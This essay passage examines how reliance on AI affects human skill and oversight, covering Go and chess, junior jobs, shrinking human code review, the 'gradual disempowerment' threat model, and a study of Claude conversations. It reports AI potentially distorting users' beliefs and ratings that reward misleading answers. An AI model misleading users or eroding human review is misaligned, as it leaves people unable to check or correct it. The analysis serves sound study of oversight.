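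The rise in tension began around 2008, however, so AlphaGo cannot have started it. Cerioli and colleagues note that early programs such as Crazy Stone appeared at about that time. But those programs were much weaker than professionals, and the earlier study by Choi and colleagues found no improvement in move quality after a version of Crazy Stone came out in 2015. Something other than these programs may have started the rise. Higher tension also does not necessarily mean better play, since beginners' games have the most tension.

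Lee has complained that studying with AI feels like reading an answer sheet. A player's personality may still appear in later choices, such as whether to attack when a safe lead would be enough, so opening patterns can't show whether it has faded. Shin Jin-seo is nicknamed "Shin-telligence" because his style closely resembles an AI's, but he attacked in the second game against KataGo when he could have waited. Choi and colleagues found that players now spend less time on standard patterns and more on later moves they cannot prepare.

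Go players used to learn from each other by replaying a finished game together and discussing where it had turned. Shin Jin-seo said in 2021 that this had become "almost meaningless" because a program shows the exact effect of each move. He also called the help from AI limitless. Players who mainly want to improve may be glad to replace an uncertain discussion with a number, but playing better does not make up for the loss to those who valued the company and the argument.

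### Cheating

Superhuman programs also make it easy to cheat in online games. In September 2020 a 13-year-old professional used one against a leading player in a tournament with $175,000 in prize money. The match was played online because of the pandemic, so nobody could watch her properly. She confessed two months later.

The 2020 study by Shin and colleagues compared this match, in which she cheated, with 51 others she had played. Her first 50 moves were on average 1.02 percentage points worse than the program's best in this match and 2.35 points worse in the others, and their quality varied less in this match. The comparison shows that the measure can detect cheating, but the researchers already knew which match to examine. Organizers who searched thousands of games for unusually good play would also flag honest players who had played very well that day.

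Cheating cannot explain most of the improvement in professional play, because the improvement began well before the pandemic. The data on young and old players end in 2019, and the data on South Korean professionals end in March 2020.

Cheating affects even players who have never used a program during a game. Someone who loses online may now wonder whether she lost to a person or a program, and someone who plays unusually well may be suspected of cheating. Either experience could weaken a player's motivation, even if she relies on AI very little.

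### Chess before and after Deep Blue

Chess players faced the same situation much earlier, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. People still play chess professionally and follow human champions such as Magnus Carlsen, so a superior machine does not have to end a game as a profession or a spectator sport.

*Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023), the best-known study of learning from chess machines, uses data on about 20,000 players from 1970 to 2000, mostly before Deep Blue. Western Europeans had access to chess computers from 1977, but Soviet players only from 1989. Comparing the two groups over time helps to separate the effect of the computers from other changes in chess.

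Players improved when they gained access to computer opponents, because a computer could replace human training partners who were hard to find. The players who benefited were weaker than the machines, such as a club player in a small town who could practise against a suitable opponent every evening. Grandmasters who could beat the machines learned little from them.

Professional Go players at every level gained from AI, probably because the new programs were better than all of them. The programs also gave players more information than early chess computers, which replied with a single move. A modern Go program compares several moves and estimates how much a mistake has weakened a player's position. In both games, people improved by using the machine between contests and then playing without it. Office workers who have AI available all day do not get this regular unaided practice, so the results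 from Go and chess may not apply to them.

The chess study provides little evidence about motivation after a machine has become unbeatable. Computers could have made chess more attractive to people who lacked partners and less attractive to those who dreamed of being the best player, human or machine. Even if the number of players rose after 1997, some people could have lost interest while others took up the game.

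### Those who stayed and those who left

Studies of professional moves only include people who still play professionally. Suppose 100 professionals are competing when superhuman programs arrive. Twenty lose interest and retire, and the other 80 study hard and play better. Tournament records would show a clear improvement, even though a fifth of the professionals had retired. If those 20 had been weaker than the rest, the average standard of play would rise even if nobody had improved.

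The main studies largely avoid this last error by adjusting for who was playing, so the improvement in move quality appears to be real. But the adjustment cannot show what happened to the motivation of the players who left.

Researchers could start by comparing retirements since 2016 with earlier retirements at similar ages, since older players retire anyway. The number of new professionals is less informative, because Go associations limit how many they admit. If 300 children compete for ten places one year and 150 the next, ten still become professionals. The number of children who start serious training would be a better measure of whether a career in Go still attracts people.

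Amateurs, who had no top rank to lose, may have reacted differently. Club membership could fall because of competition from video games, or rise because AlphaGo made Go famous. Morse says online broadcasts of professionals playing against programs are quite popular, which suggests that the machines have attracted some interest, though people can enjoy watching these games without wanting to play.

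Better play is also not a good measure of motivation among those who stayed. A player's progress depends on how long she studies and how much she learns in an hour, and AI has probably raised how much she learns in an hour. If she cuts her study from six hours a day to four but now gains two units of skill an hour instead of one, her daily gain rises from six units to eight.

A Go player may study as hard as ever but for different reasons. Once her rivals train with AI, she has to do the same or fall behind, even if she enjoys Go less. To detect this, researchers would have to ask the same players about their enjoyment and their plans over several years, and after they retire.

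## When institutions depend on AI judgement

Go professionals play their tournament games without AI, so a player who had stopped thinking for herself would soon start to lose. Most institutions have no such test. A bank, hospital or software company may use its AI system every day, and its results can stay good for years while its staff become less able to do or check the work without the system.

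The worry is that the effects on individuals could build on each other. When AI takes over routine work, firms give beginners less of it, although that work is also how people become experts. Some years later, fewer people can tell whether the system is right, so the firm relies on it for more, including the checking. By the time anyone wants to go back, the people who could do the work by hand have left. The evidence for these links varies a lot:

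| Link | Status |
|---|---|
| Beginners get less of the work that trains experts | Observed in employment data, but economists dispute the cause |
| Beginners who do the work with AI learn less from it | Observed in short experiments, for some ways of using AI |
| Fewer people become able to review the system | Plausible |
| Institutions delegate more, including the review | Observed in software |
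| Going back becomes costly | Plausible for a firm, conjectured for a society |
| People permanently lose influence over institutions | Conjectured |

All six steps together are less likely than any one of them. If each step had a 70% chance of happening, given the ones before it, the chance of all six happening would be about 12%. But a firm that runs short of experts has a problem even if the later steps never happen.

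### Fewer jobs for beginners

A junior lawyer who spends two years checking contracts for unusual clauses learns what an ordinary contract looks like. Her firm can afford to train her because clients pay for the checking. Suppose she costs $60,000 a year and does work worth $40,000, so the firm in effect invests $20,000 a year in her. If an AI system can do the same work for $5,000, her work is worth only that much and the investment rises to $55,000. The firm may prefer to hire experienced lawyers from its rivals later, but if every firm does this, nobody trains new lawyers.

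Payroll records fit this account. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used data on millions of US workers up to June 2026, found no evidence of widespread job losses. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

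The 19% is a gap between two groups, so it does not mean that a fifth of these jobs disappeared. If employment in the less exposed group had grown by 10%, employment in the exposed group would have fallen by 11%. If employment in the less exposed group had grown by 25%, employment in the exposed group would have grown slightly too.

The cause is in dispute. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates, which rose steeply in 2022 and made it more expensive for firms to expand. The November 2025 version of Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's study, which found a gap of 16%, gives some reasons to doubt this. It adjusted for shocks that hit a whole firm, and the result held when the researchers left out technology companies. The declines were also concentrated in occupations where AI does the work rather than helping people do it, as one would expect if AI were the cause.

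The timing fits the AI explanation less well. According to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the US and the UK, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT was released only at the end of November that year, and firms would have needed time to reorganise their work around it. AI probably explains part of the gap, but the data are not enough to determine how much.

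Payroll records also count jobs, not training. A firm could hire half as many juniors and teach each of them better. It could also hire as many as before but let AI do the work they learn from, and payroll data would not show the change. That could matter, since programmers with an AI assistant learned less about an unfamiliar Python library than those without one.

A shortage of experts would take years to appear. Suppose a firm has 100 experts. Each year four retire, and four juniors finish an eight-year training programme and replace them. If the firm halves its intake of juniors, it will still have 100 experts eight years later. After that it loses two a year, and in year 18 it has 80. If it then restores the old intake, the number still falls to 64 before the additional juniors finish training. This harms the firm only if AI has not reduced its need for experts by as much, so it is plausible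 but not certain that training fewer juniors would leave too few reviewers.

### A software company that doubled its output

Software development shows what can happen to review when AI makes the work much faster. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before merging it into the shared version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

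Average output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, a figure based on the 564 developers who were active in at least three months. The researchers' main estimate of AI's own contribution is smaller, an increase of about 1.5 times. Even that is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much. The review process changed even more:

| | Early in the study | Late in the study |
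|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of reviewers (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The total number of pull requests tripled, so human reviewers commented on roughly 1.7 times as many as before (3.1 × 21 / 39). But the number without any human comment roughly quadrupled, and the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

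This seems more likely to have happened because reviewers had too much to read than because they trusted AI too much. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were just as likely as the others to get a human review. They also received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review. An institution with too much to review can therefore end up with less checking even if its staff are as careful as ever.

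The results are reassuring about sudden failures. If the thinner review had let many more obvious faults through, developers would have had to undo, or revert, a larger share of the changes, but that share fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the same part of the code. The share of pull requests they merged fell gradually from 91% to 85%, so they did not start to accept everything. The typical pull request nearly doubled in size, so they did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

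However, a developer reverts a change only if someone notices the fault. Suppose 4% of changes contain a serious fault and people notice half of these faults, so they revert 2% of all changes. If the share of faulty changes doubles to 8% but people notice only a quarter of the faults, they still revert 2%. A flat revert rate is therefore consistent with both stable quality and a decline that fewer people are able to notice. The revert rate also leaves out security holes that nobody has exploited yet and code that will be hard to modify in two years.

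The study did not measure what the developers could still do unaided, or how well they understood the new code. Code review also spreads knowledge among colleagues, but an author learns very little from an approval without a comment, and about half of all pull requests got one throughout the study. The output gain was 44% in repositories created since 2022 and only 12% in older ones, which could be chance. So the company may still need people who know the older code well, and it is unclear where their successors will learn it.

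Automated review may have been a good substitute for human review. If an AI reviewer catches four fifths of the faults, a 4% fault rate falls to 0.8%, and a human check of every change may no longer be worthwhile. Automated review works less well if the reviewing system tends to miss the faults that the writing system makes. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of human review, decide in advance which changes may skip it, and track code that people no longer read.

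Evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers more than 2,000 code repositories from AI developers and other organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes that did. This gap disappears when the analysis adjusts for how much each contributor submits, so it seems to come from a few very active people. Those who operate fleets of AI agents had about half of their changes reviewed in early 2024 and less than 30% later.

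*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes written by a person together with AI closed without explicit review. Reviewers approved these co-written changes faster, and with less scrutiny, when they came from people who did not own the code than when they came from core members. The reverse was true for purely human work. Contributors who don't own the code probably know it least, so reviewers may be saving time on the changes that most need review.

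### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions may stop depending on people as AI takes over their work. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems cannot run without human work. For example, a government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to educate its citizens and keep them productive, while governments funded by oil have less reason to and tend to be less responsive.

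About 60% of US GDP goes to workers. If AI could do most of their work more cheaply, they would lose income and bargaining power. This could happen even if every AI obeyed people. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to one that didn't, and a state that insisted on it could fall behind its rivals. People would also stop preparing for work that they expect AI to take over, which the paper calls "anticipatory disinvestment". If students avoid accountancy because they expect AI to do it, firms will later find too few accountants and have another reason to use AI.

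Kulveit and colleagues expect these pressures to reinforce each other. Companies that profit from AI can spend some of the profit on influencing laws and public opinion. Solving a problem in one area can also create one in another. For example, if a government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income, it prevents poverty but leaves people dependent on a government that no longer needs them.

The argument applies even if people keep all their skills, because they would lose their bargaining power if nobody needed to pay them for their work. Deskilling would matter mainly because it makes this change harder to reverse. The paper relies on historical comparisons and reasoning about incentives, and it does not measure how far the process has gone. Its claim that the loss could become irreversible is a conjecture.

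Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out any real opposition, although people have often resisted or redirected new technologies. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but they doubt it, because pressure on one institution spreads to the others. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect opposition, but not to expect it to succeed in time. He also thinks that the expectation of very powerful AI could itself cause major social conflict, so his argument is a reason to be less certain about the outcome, but not to be much more confident that it will be safe.

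Another reply is that delegation might be good for people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that humans are often selfish and incompetent, so an AI that truly served their interests could give them more control over their situation. The post also includes a guess that these risks are ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

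A co-author defended the paper in the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. If several states in an arms race each had an AI diplomat that served it faithfully, the diplomats might negotiate an end to the race or find more sophisticated ways to commit their states to threats. The co-author was unsure whether such problems become easier or harder to solve when everyone gets smarter at once. Much of the disagreement depends on that question, and nobody has good evidence about it yet.

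*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people routinely delegate decisions but keep ways to change the rules or take the authority back, so dependence need not mean disempowerment. Their loss of influence is permanent only if they also lose every realistic means of restoring it. The same test applies to a single institution. A hospital that relies on AI can still return to human judgement if it employs doctors who can work without the system. Once the last such doctor has retired, the hospital can still switch the system off, but it may have nobody to treat the patients.

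### What people hand over to Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for early signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, so the company was studying its own product and had an interest in low figures. The other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment* and might have been inclined to look for high ones. The team published its instructions for classifying conversations, but outsiders cannot check the conversations themselves.

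The study calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions do not fit her values. Suppose she is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland when it is not. It might pressure her into ranking economic needs above nature when she otherwise would not. Or it might draft a public comment for her that misstates her position. Transcripts seldom reveal what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for such harm.

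Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's picture of reality, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About one in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user. The researchers also found signs of actual harm. People acted on a false belief or clearly adopted one in 0.048% of conversations, and acted against their own values in 0.018%. For example, some people sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and soon regretted it. In extreme cases, people asked Claude whether to shower or eat first.

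These rates are rough. A Claude model classified the conversations, and in a test more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. But the scale has only four levels, so a model that rated moderate cases as severe would still meet that standard. Because severe cases are so rare, even a few mistakes matter. If the model wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about two thirds of the 0.076% would be false alarms. The rates could also be too low, because the initial filter missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations and people who follow bad advice do not always come back to say so.

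Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which people seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average when people had acted or judged against their own values, partly because the researchers often identified these cases by the regret people expressed. Training a model only to earn good ratings could therefore reward answers that mislead people. When tested on artificial examples, one of Anthropic's own training models did little to encourage or discourage such answers.

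Between late 2024 and late 2025, potential disempowerment became more common in the rated interactions. The researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed.

The study offers little information about institutions. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with fewer than 1% of those on software. The study also does not measure lost skill, and it explicitly excludes deskilling that does not affect a person's grasp of reality or ability to act on her values, such as forgetting how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS.

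The International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers human autonomy more broadly. According to Computer Weekly, it warns that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and memory and encourage automation bias. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* adds that the report cites the Polish colonoscopy study and describes the evidence on the psychological effects of AI companions as early-stage. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* likewise presents the evidence on critical thinking as initial findings. That caution seems right, especially because the larger Norwegian study did not find the decline that the Polish one reported.

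### Can the law keep people in charge?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, relies on human oversight. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, spot malfunctions, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of a possible tendency to over-rely on the output, which the article calls automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

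These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

Making people aware of automation bias is unlikely to reduce it much on its own, since clinicians have followed wrong advice on X-rays even after hearing that the system was unreliable. Competence can also fade, which is a deeper problem. A recruiter may be an excellent judge of applicants when her company puts her in charge of a screening system. After five years of accepting its rankings, she still has the authority to override them but may no longer recognise when she should. Article 14 does not explicitly require anyone to test whether she has kept that skill.

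A regulator could ask a company to test its overseers by hiding known errors among the cases they review. If the company hid 30 errors over a year, an overseer who catches half of all errors would find about 15, and one who catches a fifth would find about 6. Chance alone would shift these numbers by two or three, so the company could usually tell the two overseers apart. The test works only where somebody knows the right answers, and an overseer who fails it still needs somewhere to practise.

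For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each catches half of the false matches and their mistakes are independent, together they catch three quarters. But if both have come to trust the system in the same way, they miss the same ones, and the second person adds almost nothing.

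The power to stop a system also depends on having people who can take over. If a benefits office replaces 50 caseworkers with five overseers, the overseers can stop a faulty system only by delaying everyone's payments. They will probably hesitate unless the fault is obvious. Article 14 can therefore work where institutions keep enough people practised at the job, but it does not directly require them to.

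### Dependence on earlier tools

People have long relied on tools to help them think, and they have usually gained from it. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of a king who feared that writing would make people forgetful and give them only the appearance of wisdom. The king was probably right that people would memorise less. But writing also let them keep records and compare arguments across centuries, and hardly anyone would want to give it up.

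The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a tool can be part of a person's mind. They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, just as someone else would recall it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the address is one of Otto's beliefs, because he always carries the notebook, consults it easily and trusts it without hesitation. On this view, taking away the notebook would harm Otto much as an injury to his memory would, and it makes little sense to say that using it makes him worse at remembering.

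An AI assistant on a phone meets some of these conditions. It is nearly always there, and many people accept its answers without hesitation. But Otto found out the address and wrote it down himself, whereas an assistant often gives people conclusions they have never considered. Clark and Chalmers mention that Otto had consciously endorsed the information in the past, though they were unsure whether this was essential. A company can also change an assistant overnight by updating it, which does not happen to Otto's notebook. Even if an assistant can be part of someone's mind, it may be a part she has not examined and does not control.

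The comparison between AI and calculators holds for narrow tasks. A calculator does the long division, but the person using it decides what to divide and whether the answer makes sense. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI differs because it can increasingly do the calculation and also decide when to do it. The difference is small when people use AI only to tidy up a text they have thought through, as many do, but large when a manager asks AI which of two employees to dismiss and follows the answer.

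Division of labour is a better comparison, because it involves depending on someone else's judgement. Most people cannot check their doctor's diagnosis, and nobody calls this over-reliance. They can trust doctors partly because other doctors can check the diagnosis and tend to make different mistakes. A patient who doubts a diagnosis can get a second opinion, but if both doctors rely on the same AI system, the second opinion may repeat the first. Relying on AI is therefore most like relying on an expert when independent experts still exist, and there would be none if a whole profession lost its skills.

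Depending on an AI system is also safer when people can find out that it was wrong. Forecasters can safely depend on a weather model they could never replace by hand, because the next day's weather shows whether its forecast was right. A parole board that follows an AI system's advice learns what happens to the prisoners it releases, but not what the others would have done if released, so the system's mistakes could keep harmless people in prison for years without anyone noticing.
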